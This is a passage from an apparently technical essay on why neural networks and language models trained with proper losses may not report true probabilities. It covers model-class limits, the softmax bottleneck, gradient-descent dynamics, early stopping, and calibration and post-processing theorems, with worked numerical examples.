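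With a slope of zero, the model would report 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but ignores x, and its log loss would be 0.693 nats. The fitted curve has a loss of about 0.424, and the entropy is 0.347. Minimizing log loss favors the fitted curve over the calibrated predictor because the curve captures most of the information in x, which lowers the loss by more than the miscalibration raises it. The best slope also depends on the loss. Under squared loss it is only about 1.1, and the report at x = 0.9 is about 0.74.

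Adding capacity solves this particular problem. A network with two hidden units can have a logit that is very negative below −1, near zero in the middle and very positive above 1, so it can approximate the staircase as closely as we like. This works because the missing functions are simple and easy to identify. In a large network, usually nobody knows which functions are missing.

### Matching the loss to a decision

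If no member of the class is accurate everywhere, one can still choose where the errors fall by choosing the weight function w. Buja and colleagues interpret this function in terms of decisions. Suppose a user acts whenever the report exceeds a threshold c, with a loss of c for acting needlessly and 1 − c for wrongly failing to act. Every proper loss is a weighted average of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds, with weight w(c) on threshold c. The log loss puts very heavy weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

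Buja and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti (2003). Each input is a point in a square, and its true probability is the angle between the horizontal axis and the line from one corner to the point, divided by 90 degrees. Points with the same true probability therefore lie on a straight line from that corner. A logistic regression's lines of equal predicted probability are always parallel, so the model can match any one of the true lines but not all of them. When Buja and colleagues fitted the model to 4,000 simulated points with the log loss, its line for 0.3 ran almost parallel to the true line for 0.5. With a loss whose weight is concentrated around 0.3, the model's line for 0.3 lay close to the true one.

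The advantage on real data was smaller. On the diabetes data, they compared ordinary logistic regression with a version whose loss was weighted toward high probabilities, using 200 random splits into training and test cases. The weighted version led to clearly better decisions at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline improvement at 0.9 and slightly worse decisions at 0.5. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, add that fitting a model with a particular proper score helps only if the model is compatible enough with the true process for the score to reward what it is meant to reward. So knowing that a network was trained with a proper loss is not enough to know which of its reports are accurate. They may be accurate around 0.5 but poor around 0.99, where a safety decision might depend on them.

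### The softmax bottleneck

Language models tie reports together in their last layer. The layers below turn the text so far into a list of D numbers, the hidden state. Each of the V tokens in the vocabulary also has a list of D numbers. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The softmax function then turns the V logits into probabilities. V is usually much larger than D. To study this layer, Godey and Artzi (2026, *Lost in Backpropagation*) trained language models with a V of 49,152 and a D of at most 4,096.

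Zhilin Yang and colleagues described the resulting limit, called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. The logits form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. Every row is a combination of the same D rows, so the table has rank at most D. Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts a constant from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log probabilities form a table of rank greater than D + 1, no setting of the weights can reproduce it, however powerful the layers below are.

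A larger D raises the limit on rank but does not remove every constraint. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) recounts that researchers once believed a large hidden state would overcome the bottleneck, until Chang and McCallum (2022) found that linear relations among the token vectors, such as those behind word analogies, still restrict the reports. For example, suppose that the vectors for "king" and "man" differ by exactly as much as the vectors for "queen" and "woman". In every context, the logits then satisfy

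logit(king) + logit(woman) = logit(queen) + logit(man),

so the product of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" always equals the product for "queen" and "man". Now take a sentence in which the next word is "king" half the time and "woman" half the time. Under the log loss, the best feasible report gives all four words a probability of 0.25. Half the probability goes to words that never occur there, and the excess loss is 0.69 nats. In trained models such relations hold only approximately, so the real restriction is looser than this.

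Researchers disagree about how much the bottleneck matters in practice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) says that it partly limits what models can express. But a model can still give the most likely token its correct probability. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough for this, whatever the vocabulary size V. If the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, a hidden state that points at one token gives that token the largest logit. Lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability from 1/V toward 1. The other tokens' probabilities then follow from their positions on the circle, so the model can't set them separately.

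With more dimensions, the model can set more of the token probabilities. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a last layer with random weights can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the most likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large models. The probabilities of the many unlikely tokens could still be wrong, which matters when estimating how likely a rare but harmful output is.

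*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested whether the bottleneck explains the errors of trained models. For a string of tokens from the training data, one can count how often each token comes next. A model that could represent any function would minimize the training loss by reporting exactly these frequencies. Izzo compared them with the reports of Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, on about 84,000 strings chosen to vary in length and rarity. The total variation distance between the reports and the frequencies was at most 0.0056 on a fifth of the strings, but close to its maximum of 1 on others.

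Izzo then fitted a table of logits to the same frequencies, constrained only to a rank of 2,560, the hidden width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This table came far closer to the frequencies than even the largest trained models did, so the bottleneck accounts for at most a small part of the models' errors on these strings.

The result may not carry over to all text. Izzo's table covered only 84,000 strings, while the models made about 300 billion predictions in training, and Izzo leaves open whether so low a rank would suffice for many more strings. The strings may also be unusually easy for a low-rank table. For half of them, the next-token frequencies had an entropy below 0.24 nats, which means that the same token nearly always followed a given string, and two dimensions are enough to get a single dominant token right.

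The more troubling errors were on strings with many possible continuations. Among strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model's error rose steeply with the entropy of the continuation frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.81). One of these strings is a fragment of Java code that declares a text field and stops before the field's name. It occurred 14,151 times, yet the model's report was more spread out than the frequencies, with a total variation distance of 0.79 between them. Izzo was surprised that the model represented genuine uncertainty so poorly with this much data.

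This does not show that the model is unable to represent these frequencies. A short string is the model's whole input only at the start of each 2,048-token training passage, so such inputs contribute little to the loss. As with the rare inputs discussed earlier, the model can make large errors on them with only a small excess loss. Izzo also suggests that models put less capacity into short inputs for this reason. The fit was better, though still imperfect, on longer inputs with many possible continuations.

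### When the class contains an accurate predictor

A network can also fail to learn a function it can represent. Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow last layer causes such failures, because training sends corrections back through it. The loss yields a correction for each of the V logits, but only a D-dimensional summary reaches the layers below. In several families of language models, this step removed 95 to 99 percent of the correction's size (norm).

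To measure the effect on training, they built eight models with the same 2-billion-parameter network below the last layer and limited the last layer's rank to values from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the data. A lower rank limits both what a model can represent and what it can learn, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

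They therefore made up a language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. For any vocabulary size, some setting of the weights predicts the repetitions almost perfectly, so the model class is not the obstacle. They trained a network with a hidden width of 576 on vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With the largest vocabularies, it failed to converge properly at any learning rate they tried, although even in the largest one each symbol occurred about 300 times in the training data. The excess loss here comes from optimization. The experiment doesn't show how much of a real language model's excess loss has the same cause, but it does show that a persistent error is not enough to infer a limit of the model class.

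Scale reduces some of these problems. Width usually grows with model size, and Godey and Artzi saw improvements up to the largest width they tested. In Izzo's tests, the agreement between reports and frequencies generally improved with scale, although the comparison is less reliable for the two largest Pythia models because their developers initialized them incorrectly.

Izzo also compared copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. Copies of the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, differed more from each other, on average, than from the frequencies. The opposite was true for the two larger models in this comparison. The larger models thus seem to converge to a shared set of reports that still differs from the frequencies, as one would expect from White's result. But part of the remaining difference is not an error, because many of the strings occurred only once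 or twice, and a model that copied those frequencies would be overfitting.

### Questions the network cannot work out

Sometimes the input determines the answer, but finding it takes more computation than the network can do. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, runs a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Suppose the input is an odd number close to 10¹⁰⁰ and the outcome is whether it is prime. The number determines the outcome, so p(x) is exactly 0 or 1 and the entropy is zero.

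About one in 115 odd numbers of this size is prime. If the network can't extract anything useful from the digits, its best feasible report is about 0.009 for every such number. If it can check for divisibility by 3, 5 and 7, it can report 0 for their multiples and about 0.019 for the rest. In both cases the network gives a single report to each group of inputs that it lacks the computation to tell apart, and its reports are calibrated. More computation splits the groups further and lowers the expected loss under every strictly proper loss.

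A real network may not merge inputs so neatly. It might use rough shortcuts that work for some numbers and fail on others, which links its reports for different inputs, as in the toy class with q² and q. The best reports it can produce could then be uncalibrated.

Even a calibrated report of 0.019 is an unusual kind of probability, because in ordinary probability theory anything that follows logically from what one knows has probability 1. The report can also depend on how the question is written. The network might report 0.019 for a composite number written in digits and 0 for the same number written as 11 times another number. Each could be the best feasible report for that form of the input.

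Limited computation, like limited context, can inflate an estimate of the entropy floor. Reporting 0.009 for every number in the example gives a log loss of about 0.05 nats. All of this loss is excess, but a scaling-law fit would count it as part of the floor if none of the fitted models could do better.

A model can do more computation if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, which is known as chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), whom Izzo cites, showed that this increases what transformers can express. It also changes the input to which the proper loss applies. When the model reaches its answer, that input includes the steps it has written, so p(x) is the probability of each continuation given those steps. If a step contains a mistake, the most likely continuation may be the wrong answer that follows from it. The probability that the model answers "prime" is an average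 over all the sequences of steps it might write, and the next-token loss does not score that average directly.

Larger networks do more computation per token, so they can work out some answers that smaller ones can only estimate. But no fixed network can work out every answer, because some problems require computation that grows faster with input length than the computation any given transformer performs. On long enough inputs to such a problem, the network's best feasible report must differ from p(x), no matter how much data it trains on.

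## What gradient descent secures before the minimum is reached

Training rarely finds the best feasible report exactly. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural network training, starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent does the same using the loss on a few examples at a time. Both usually stop well short of any minimum. Under the log loss, though, each step has a simple relation to the true probabilities at any parameter values, even far from a minimum.

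### The push on a single report

The network computes a logit z, and the sigmoid turns it into the report q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an outcome y, the log loss is

−y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

Its derivative with respect to q is (q − y)/(q(1 − q)). The report changes with the logit at the rate q(1 − q). Multiplying the two cancels this factor:

derivative of the log loss with respect to the logit = q − y.

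The derivative of the log loss with respect to the logit is the residual, the report q minus the outcome. Its average over outcomes is q − p, where p is the true probability. Gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction, so the average update is proportional to p − q. This raises a report that is too low, lowers one that is too high, and is zero only when the report is correct.

The push from a single example often points the wrong way. Suppose p = 0.7 and q = 0.9. The push is +0.1, away from p, when the event happens and −0.9 when it doesn't. The first case is more common, but the average push is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2, which is toward p.

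Because of this noise, a report never settles if the step size stays constant. If one logit is trained on fresh outcomes forever, its long-run average change must be zero, so its reports average exactly p over time. With p = 0.7 and a step size of 0.1, the report at any moment is typically off by about 0.05, and smaller steps reduce this error.

The same derivation works for softmax: the average push on each token's logit is the token's true conditional probability minus its reported probability.

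### How one correction disturbs another report

Because inputs share weights, correcting one report moves others, and the size of this effect can be calculated. After a small step of size η on an example with input x′ and outcome y′, the logit for another input x changes by about

−η · k(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′).

k(x, x′) is the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's effect on the logit for x multiplied by its effect on the logit for x′. If k is zero, training on x′ does not change the report for x. If k is large, correcting the report for x′ also changes the report for x, whether or not that report needed correcting.

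For example, suppose a predictor has a single weight w and computes the logit wx. Inputs A (x = 1) and B (x = 2) are equally common and have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. Training starts at w = 0.847, where the predictor correctly reports 0.7 for A but reports 0.845 for B. The table shows gradient descent on the population loss.

| | Report for A (truth 0.7) | Report for B (truth 0.5) | Population log loss |
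|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.813 |
| After one step of size 1 | 0.623 | 0.732 | 0.719 |
| Where the gradient is zero | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.685 |

The loss falls throughout, and the report for B improves, but the report for A goes from exactly right to 0.16 too low. Gradient descent can thus produce the kind of reversal described earlier, even with unlimited training data and small steps. The push toward p(x) holds for each logit taken alone, but each parameter update combines these pushes into a compromise.

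### What holds at a stationary point

The last row of the table shows a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops. The errors there are −0.16 for A and +0.08 for B, and they cancel when weighted by the inputs, 1 for A and 2 for B. A similar cancellation occurs in any network trained to a stationary point of the log loss.

The last layer of a network computes the logit from a list of numbers h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, its features:

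z = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b.

The derivative of the training loss with respect to wⱼ is the average of (f(x) − y)·hⱼ(x) over the training examples, and the derivative with respect to the constant b is the average of f(x) − y. At a stationary point, all these derivatives are zero. The average report therefore equals the frequency of the event in the training data, and the residuals f(x) − y are uncorrelated with every feature. If some linear combination of the features is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, the average report on medical training questions also equals the frequency of the event among those questions.

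The equality of averages depends on the constant b. The one-weight predictor above has no constant term, and at its stationary point its reports average 56 percent while the event happens 60 percent of the time.

The log loss is convex in the logit because its second derivative, q(1 − q), is never negative. The logit is linear in the last layer's weights, so for fixed features the training loss is convex in those weights too. Any stationary point with respect to those weights is therefore a global minimum over them. Once training reaches one, no other linear readout of the same features has a lower training loss. This rules out an improvement in training loss from temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant. It also means that a linear probe fitted to these features can't predict the training outcomes with a lower log loss than the network's own reports, although a probe of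 earlier layers might.

This is still much weaker than truthfulness. The logistic regression described earlier, whose true probabilities rise in steps, sits at the global minimum for its class, so no change of temperature lowers its loss. But replacing each report with the frequency of the event among inputs that receive that report would cut the loss from 0.424 nats to the entropy, 0.347. Stationarity rules out gains from scaling or shifting the logits, but a nonlinear transformation of them can still lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues therefore distinguish a vanishing gradient from the condition they connect to calibration, which is that applying a simple smooth function to the reports cannot lower the loss.

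The gradient can also be zero when the features are useless. Suppose all of a network's weights are zero except the constant b, so every feature is zero and the network gives every input the same report. If that report is the overall frequency of the event, the gradient is zero. In the earlier example with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the network reports 0.5 for both inputs, and its excess log loss is 0.19 nats. Training from random initial weights avoids this particular point, but the example shows that a zero gradient puts no general limit on the excess loss.

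Real training doesn't satisfy even these conditions exactly. Weight decay, a common practice, adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so the total gradient is zero when the average of (f(x) − y)·hⱼ(x) equals −λwⱼ rather than zero. The penalty keeps the logits small enough that scaling them up slightly would lower the unpenalized training loss. Training also stops while the gradient is still nonzero. Many training schedules shrink the step size almost to zero, so the parameters stop moving even if the gradient hasn't vanished.

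In both cases, convexity limits how much switching to another readout of the same features can lower the training loss. The reduction is at most the length of the last layer's gradient times the distance between the two sets of weights. For example, if λ = 0.001 and the weights have length 10, weight decay leaves a gradient of length 0.01, so a readout at a distance of 2 can lower the training loss by at most 0.02 nats. Anyone with access to the network can check this by refitting the last layer and seeing how far the training loss falls.

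### Proper losses with almost no gradient

The simple gradient q − y depends on combining the log loss with the sigmoid. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, give the general rule. For any differentiable proper loss, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the logit is

(q − p) · w(q) · q(1 − q),

where w is the weight function introduced in the previous section. The last two factors are never negative, so the push never points away from the truth. But they can make it extremely small.

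For the log loss, w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), so the two factors multiply to 1. For the squared loss, w(q) = 2, so they multiply to 2q(1 − q), which is close to zero whenever the report is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the report is 0.001 and the true probability is 0.5. Both losses are strictly proper, so both have their minimum at 0.5, but the size of the gradient is about 0.5 under the log loss and about 0.001 under the squared loss. If gradient descent updates the logit directly with step size 1, the report rises to 0.4 after 17 steps under the log loss, but only after more than 1,000 under the squared loss.

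When inputs share parameters, a weak gradient can leave training stuck in a local minimum, not just slow it down. Reid and Williamson prove that the expected loss on a single input has only one minimum as the logit varies, but a sum of such functions can have several. They conclude that a proper loss doesn't guarantee a training loss without suboptimal local minima.

Gradient descent on the squared loss can move away from the best weight even when a predictor has only one weight w, with logit wx. Suppose the event never happens when x = 1 and always happens when x = 10. The best weight under the squared loss is about 0.2, where the two losses add up to 0.32. If training starts at w = −1, the predicted probability for x = 10 is about 0.00005, which is almost completely wrong, but the gradient from that case is negligible. The much larger gradient from x = 1 pushes w further down, away from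 the best weight, and the total loss falls from 1.07 toward 1. Under the log loss, the gradient from x = 10 dominates and pushes w up, toward the single minimum.

The problem comes from the final function paired with the squared loss, not from the loss itself. Reid and Williamson show that every proper loss with a suitable weight function has a matching final function, called its canonical link, that makes the two extra factors cancel and the loss convex in the network's output. For the log loss, this function is the sigmoid. For the squared loss, it is a straight line, so the network would output the probability directly and something else would have to keep it between 0 and 1. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) extends canonical links to any number of outcomes. A reader told that a network was trained with a proper loss should therefore also ask how the network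 turns its last numbers into probabilities.

### Separable training data

The average push described so far is toward the true probabilities because it is averaged over the whole distribution. On a finite training set, gradient descent can instead push a large network toward the minimum described earlier, where the network outputs 0 or 1 for every training example.

A training set is separable if some setting of the weights gives a positive logit to every example where the event happened and a negative logit to every example where it didn't. This is common when the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples, even if the outcomes are partly or entirely random. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out what gradient descent does to a linear predictor on such data.

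The log loss has no stationary point at finite weights on separable data. Moving any weights slightly in the direction of the separating weights raises the logit of every example where the event happened and lowers the logit of every other example, so each example's loss falls. Soudry and colleagues prove that the training loss falls toward zero in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the weights grow in proportion to log t. The report on each training example therefore approaches 0 or 1.

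Training can lower the training loss at every step and still make a report less truthful. Suppose an input with p = 0.7 appears once in the training set, the event happened, and the input's logit can move freely. Starting from a report of 0.5, training in steps of size 1 passes the correct report of 0.7 after about two steps. After 1,000 steps the report is about 0.999, and the expected loss on new outcomes for this input is about 2.1 nats. After a million steps the expected loss is about 4.1 nats, whereas the correct report's expected loss is the entropy, 0.61 nats.

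Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the log loss and no weight decay. The table shows some of their results. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the validation images were not used in training.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
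|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network became better at picking the right class, but its validation loss more than doubled, raising the excess loss by about 0.66 nats. If the misclassified images account for nearly all of the final loss, the network typically gave their correct class a probability of about one in 500,000.

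Soudry and colleagues argue that the validation loss rises because the weights grow, and that the model isn't getting worse, since its choice of class still improves. They advise using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training. That makes sense for a classifier that only has to name a class, but it is bad advice for anyone who needs truthful probabilities. In this run, stopping by validation error would select epoch 4,000, while stopping by validation loss would select epoch 50. Two networks trained on the same proper loss can thus differ greatly in truthfulness because their developers chose different stopping rules.

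### Early stopping

In the single-example case, training passed through the correct report, 0.7, on its way to 1. Stopping there isn't a practical method, because the right moment to stop depends on p, and if the event hadn't happened, training would have moved the report away from 0.7 from the start. Early stopping works when many examples share a pattern, because their gradients add up and training often learns the pattern before it fits the noise in individual examples.

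*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind for a neural network with one hidden layer, where gradient descent on the log loss trains only the weights leading into that layer. The inputs must be bounded, but the true probabilities can be any function of them. As the number of examples, the width of the network and the training time increase together, the population loss approaches the entropy, so the reports approach p(x) on average. The theorem covers all the sources of excess loss, including the limits of the model class.

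In both the paper and the work on linear predictors described next, "calibration" means that the average squared distance between the reports and p(x) goes to zero. This is much stronger than calibration as defined earlier.

The widths in the theorem are very large. To bring the excess loss down to ε on noisy data, the proof uses a width of about 1/ε⁸ if one knows how far the weights should move, and about 1/ε^(40/3) if not. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these widths are 100 million and about 20 trillion hidden units for an excess of 0.1 nats, which still allows an average error of 0.22. The theorem also covers only weights that stay close to their random starting values, but the hidden features of practical networks change a great deal during training.

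Ji and colleagues show that with a single numerical input and noisy outcomes, a predictor that fits every training example and doesn't vary too wildly between them can't reach the best possible test error. They don't prove that their networks need early stopping.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compare early stopping with indefinite training for linear predictors. They assume Gaussian inputs, noisy outcomes, at least as many dimensions as examples, and a true probability p(x) that is exactly the sigmoid of some linear function of the input, so the class contains p(x). They prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the excess loss goes to zero as the number of examples grows. They also prove that if training continues forever, the population loss goes to infinity and the average squared error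 of the reports stays above a positive constant.

One of Wu and colleagues' stopping rules illustrates why early stopping works. It ends training at the first step where the training loss is no higher than the loss of the true probabilities on the same examples. On noisy data that loss is well above zero, and a predictor can get far below it only by fitting noise in the sample. Wu and colleagues show that before training stops, the weights are no farther from the true weights than the true weights are from zero, which prevents the extreme logits that separable data would otherwise produce.

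This rule requires knowing the true probabilities, so nobody can apply it directly. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists, and in practice developers look for one with held-out data. If the class does not contain p(x), the bound on the loss still holds relative to the best linear predictor, but the paper gives no bound on the distance between the reports and the true probabilities.

Early stopping acts much like weight decay. For any smooth convex training loss, Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps of gradient descent with step size η to the exact minimizer of the same loss plus weight decay of strength 1/(ηt). The two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of less than 3.5. Both methods leave residuals that are correlated with the features on the training set. On noisy data, stopping short of a stationary point of the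 training loss can make the reports more accurate.

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, drop the assumption that the class contains p(x). In their model, inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each label, and noise flips a fraction of the labels. They prove that, for a broad family of input distributions, gradient descent on the log loss, stopped at the right time, has close to the lowest classification error rate that any method could guarantee from the same amount of data. For predictors that fit every training label, the excess error rate can shrink no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of examples. In one case, the excess shrinks as n^(−2/3) with early stopping. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess of 0.05 takes about 90 examples at the n^(−2/3) rate and about 500 million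 at the 1/log n rate.

Their result is about choosing the right label, not about the accuracy of the reported probabilities. If noise flips one label in ten, the true probability is always between 0.1 and 0.9, but a linear logit produces reports arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 for extreme inputs. That error comes from the model class, so early stopping can't remove it.

### Deep networks

None of these theorems covers a deep network in which all layers train together. Soudry and colleagues extend their results to a few special cases, such as a last layer whose input features have stopped changing and become separable. The CIFAR-10 results match the pattern in their theory, but the theory doesn't guarantee that match.

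Recent experiments suggest that deep networks may not need early stopping on noisy data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars with fixed random labels. Smaller and shallower networks first improved on new images of cats and dogs, then got worse as they memorized the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks barely got worse, and they reached their lowest test error after they had fit every car's random label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw the same behavior with several architectures and training methods, including training with the log loss.

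They then proved, in a simpler setting, that fitting all the noise is sometimes best. The setting uses the squared loss and a kernel method, a predictor with fixed features that compares each new input with the training inputs. The outcome depends on the balance between the part of the kernel that learns the shared rule and the part that can memorize individual labels. For some kernels early stopping is necessary, while for others the test error falls until the predictor fits every label. At the boundary between these two groups, the final predictor has the lowest test error of all. How deep networks might reach a similar balance is an open question.

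These experiments measured how often the networks chose the wrong class, so they don't show that the probabilities the networks gave late in training matched the true ones. The true probability of either label for a car was one half, but a network that has memorized the labels assigns each training car to one of the two labels. The test set contained no new cars, so the reported test error leaves out the inputs whose outcomes were most uncertain. In the CIFAR-10 run, classification error also fell late in training, while the log loss rose sharply.

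For large language models, the more important difference is the amount of data. In single-pass training, every step uses new examples, so the expected gradient is that of the population loss, and the expected push on each logit moves the prediction toward p(x) rather than toward a memorized outcome. Błasiok and colleagues contrast this with older image classifiers, which were trained to fit small datasets completely, so lowering the training loss was very different from lowering the test loss.

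Single-pass training removes the problem of separable data, but not the disturbance between inputs, the limits of the features or the noise from finite steps. The separability problem can also return if developers later fine-tune the model with many passes over a few thousand examples, because the model can then fit those outcomes completely, and the log loss again pushes its reports toward 0 and 1.

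## Testing whether reports are calibrated despite imperfect training

We usually can't tell how close a network's reports are to p(x), because p(x) is unknown. Calibration is easier to check. With enough reports and outcomes, anyone can count how often the event happens among inputs that receive the same report. This doesn't require estimating the entropy floor or assuming anything about how well training went.

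Suppose a network reports 0.8 on half of its inputs and 0.2 on the other half. The event happens 70 percent of the time when the report is 0.8 and 30 percent of the time when it is 0.2, so both reports are too extreme by 0.1.

### How to measure miscalibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between a report and the frequency of the event among inputs that receive it. The two-report network has an ECE of 0.1. In practice, a network rarely gives two inputs exactly the same report, so researchers usually group reports into bins before computing the ECE.

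The unbinned ECE can jump when the reports barely change. Suppose two inputs are equally common, the event never happens for one and always happens for the other, and a network reports 0.5 for both. This network is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If it instead reports 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, its predictions improve slightly, but its ECE rises to 0.499 because each report now belongs to a single input.

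Błasiok and colleagues therefore use the smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster proposed in 2008. Imagine an auditor who sees only the report v and assigns it a weight η(v) between −1 and 1. The weight may not change faster than the report does, so reports of 0.499 and 0.501 get weights that differ by at most 0.002. Then

smooth calibration error = largest possible average of (y − f(x)) · η(f(x)),

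where the auditor chooses η to make the average as large as possible. For the two-report network, the average of y − f(x) is −0.1 at the report 0.8 and +0.1 at 0.2. Each report covers half the inputs, so the auditor's score is 0.05 × (η(0.2) − η(0.8)). The reports are 0.6 apart, so the weights can differ by at most 0.6, and the smooth calibration error is 0.03. For the network that reports 0.499 and 0.501, it is only about 0.0005.

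The smooth calibration error is zero exactly when the predictor is perfectly calibrated. It is also within constant factors of the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, so a small value means small changes to the reports would make them calibrated.

### The gain from post-processing

If the two-report network's developers noticed the error, they could replace every 0.8 with 0.7 and every 0.2 with 0.3. This would lower the expected squared loss by 0.01 without retraining or looking at the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor's expected loss can be lowered this way if and only if the predictor is miscalibrated.

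Their theorem concerns post-processing that changes each report v to v + η(v), where η again changes no faster than the report does and the result stays between 0 and 1. The allowed corrections can stretch or squeeze the scale of reports, but they can't reverse its order or introduce jumps. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that any of them achieves. For every predictor and every distribution of data,

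(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

In the example, this says that 0.0009 ≤ 0.01 ≤ 0.06.

The proof only expands a square. Write f for the report. After a correction η, the expected squared loss is

old loss − 2 × average of (y − f)·η(f) + average of η(f)².

The first average is at most the smooth calibration error, and the second is never negative. So no correction can reduce the loss by more than twice the smooth calibration error, which proves the right-hand inequality.

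For the left-hand inequality, let η be the auditor's best weight function and β the smooth calibration error it achieves. We change each report by β·η(f). Since η² is at most 1, the formula gives a new loss of at most the old loss − 2β² + β², which equals the old loss − β². We then replace any report below 0 with 0 and any report above 1 with 1, which can't increase the loss because outcomes are 0 or 1. The gap is therefore at least β².

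Under the theorem, a predictor is nearly calibrated if no smooth function applied to its reports would lower the loss by much, even if the predictor is far from the best feasible report. The model class doesn't have to contain p(x), and the optimizer doesn't have to find a minimum of any kind.

The two inequalities are as tight as they can be. The network that reports 0.499 and 0.501 nearly attains equality in the upper one, with a gap of about 0.001. A network that always reports 0.51 for a fair coin attains equality in the lower one, since its smooth calibration error is 0.01 and its gap is 0.0001. Because the lower inequality squares the calibration error, a small gap is a fairly weak guarantee of calibration. For example, a gap of 0.01 shows only that the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

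### The version for log loss

The same statement fails if we simply replace the squared loss with the log loss. In a counterexample from Błasiok and colleagues, two equally common inputs have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the reports for them approach 0 and 1. The smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the gain in log loss from correcting the reports grows without limit, because the log loss of a wrong prediction grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty.

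The theorem holds again if both the corrections and the auditor's weights depend on the logit z instead of the report. A correction now changes z to z + η(z), where η changes no faster than z and stays between −4 and 4. The auditor's weight stays between −1 and 1 and changes at most a quarter as fast as z. With these definitions,

2 × (logit calibration error)² ≤ logit post-processing gap ≤ 4 × logit calibration error.

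The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than the logit version, so it is at most √(gap/2).

This follows from the shape of the log loss, whose slope in the logit is f − y and whose curvature, f(1 − f), is between 0 and 1/4. Because the curvature is never negative, a correction can reduce the average loss by no more than the average of (y − f)·η(z), which is at most four times the logit calibration error. Changing the logit by 4β times the auditor's weight reduces the average loss by at least 4β² − 2β² = 2β², because the curvature is at most 1/4.

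For the two-report network, the logits are about 1.39 and −1.39, and the logit calibration error is 0.035. Correcting the reports to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.028 nats. This gap alone implies only that the smooth calibration error is at most 0.12, which is four times its actual value.

### Does training close the gap?

Błasiok and colleagues prove a calibration guarantee for an idealized kind of training that minimizes the population loss plus λ times the predictor's complexity, for example its number of layers. If the model class includes every allowed correction of each of its members, and a correction adds at most 1 to the complexity, then the exact minimizer of the penalized squared loss has a post-processing gap of at most λ, and so a smooth calibration error of at most √λ.

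To see why, suppose each layer adds a penalty of 0.001 and one extra layer can carry out any correction. The two-report network can't be the minimizer, because adding a layer that maps 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.3 would reduce the loss by 0.01 and increase the penalty by only 0.001. The result doesn't cover logistic regression, which was miscalibrated in the earlier example, because the class of logistic models doesn't include such corrections. The result doesn't require the class to contain p(x), but it still requires an exact global minimum.

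Stochastic gradient descent is conjectured, but not proven, to close the gap in a deep network. Błasiok and colleagues offer several informal reasons to expect this. Developers who could lower the test loss by adding a layer would probably have added one. Many theorists also suspect that gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing a loss with some complexity penalty. Finally, a deep network may need only an easy update to correct its own reports, and training would already have found that update. They call this last idea "informal and speculative", and they have no proof that training on natural data gives a calibrated network. Gradient descent can miss simple improvements, as when Godey and Artzi's network failed to learn to repeat a symbol although suitable weights existed.

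The conjecture also applies only to the population loss, so it doesn't cover networks that memorize their training examples. For a particular network, one can measure the gap instead of relying on the conjecture.

### What recalibration cannot recover

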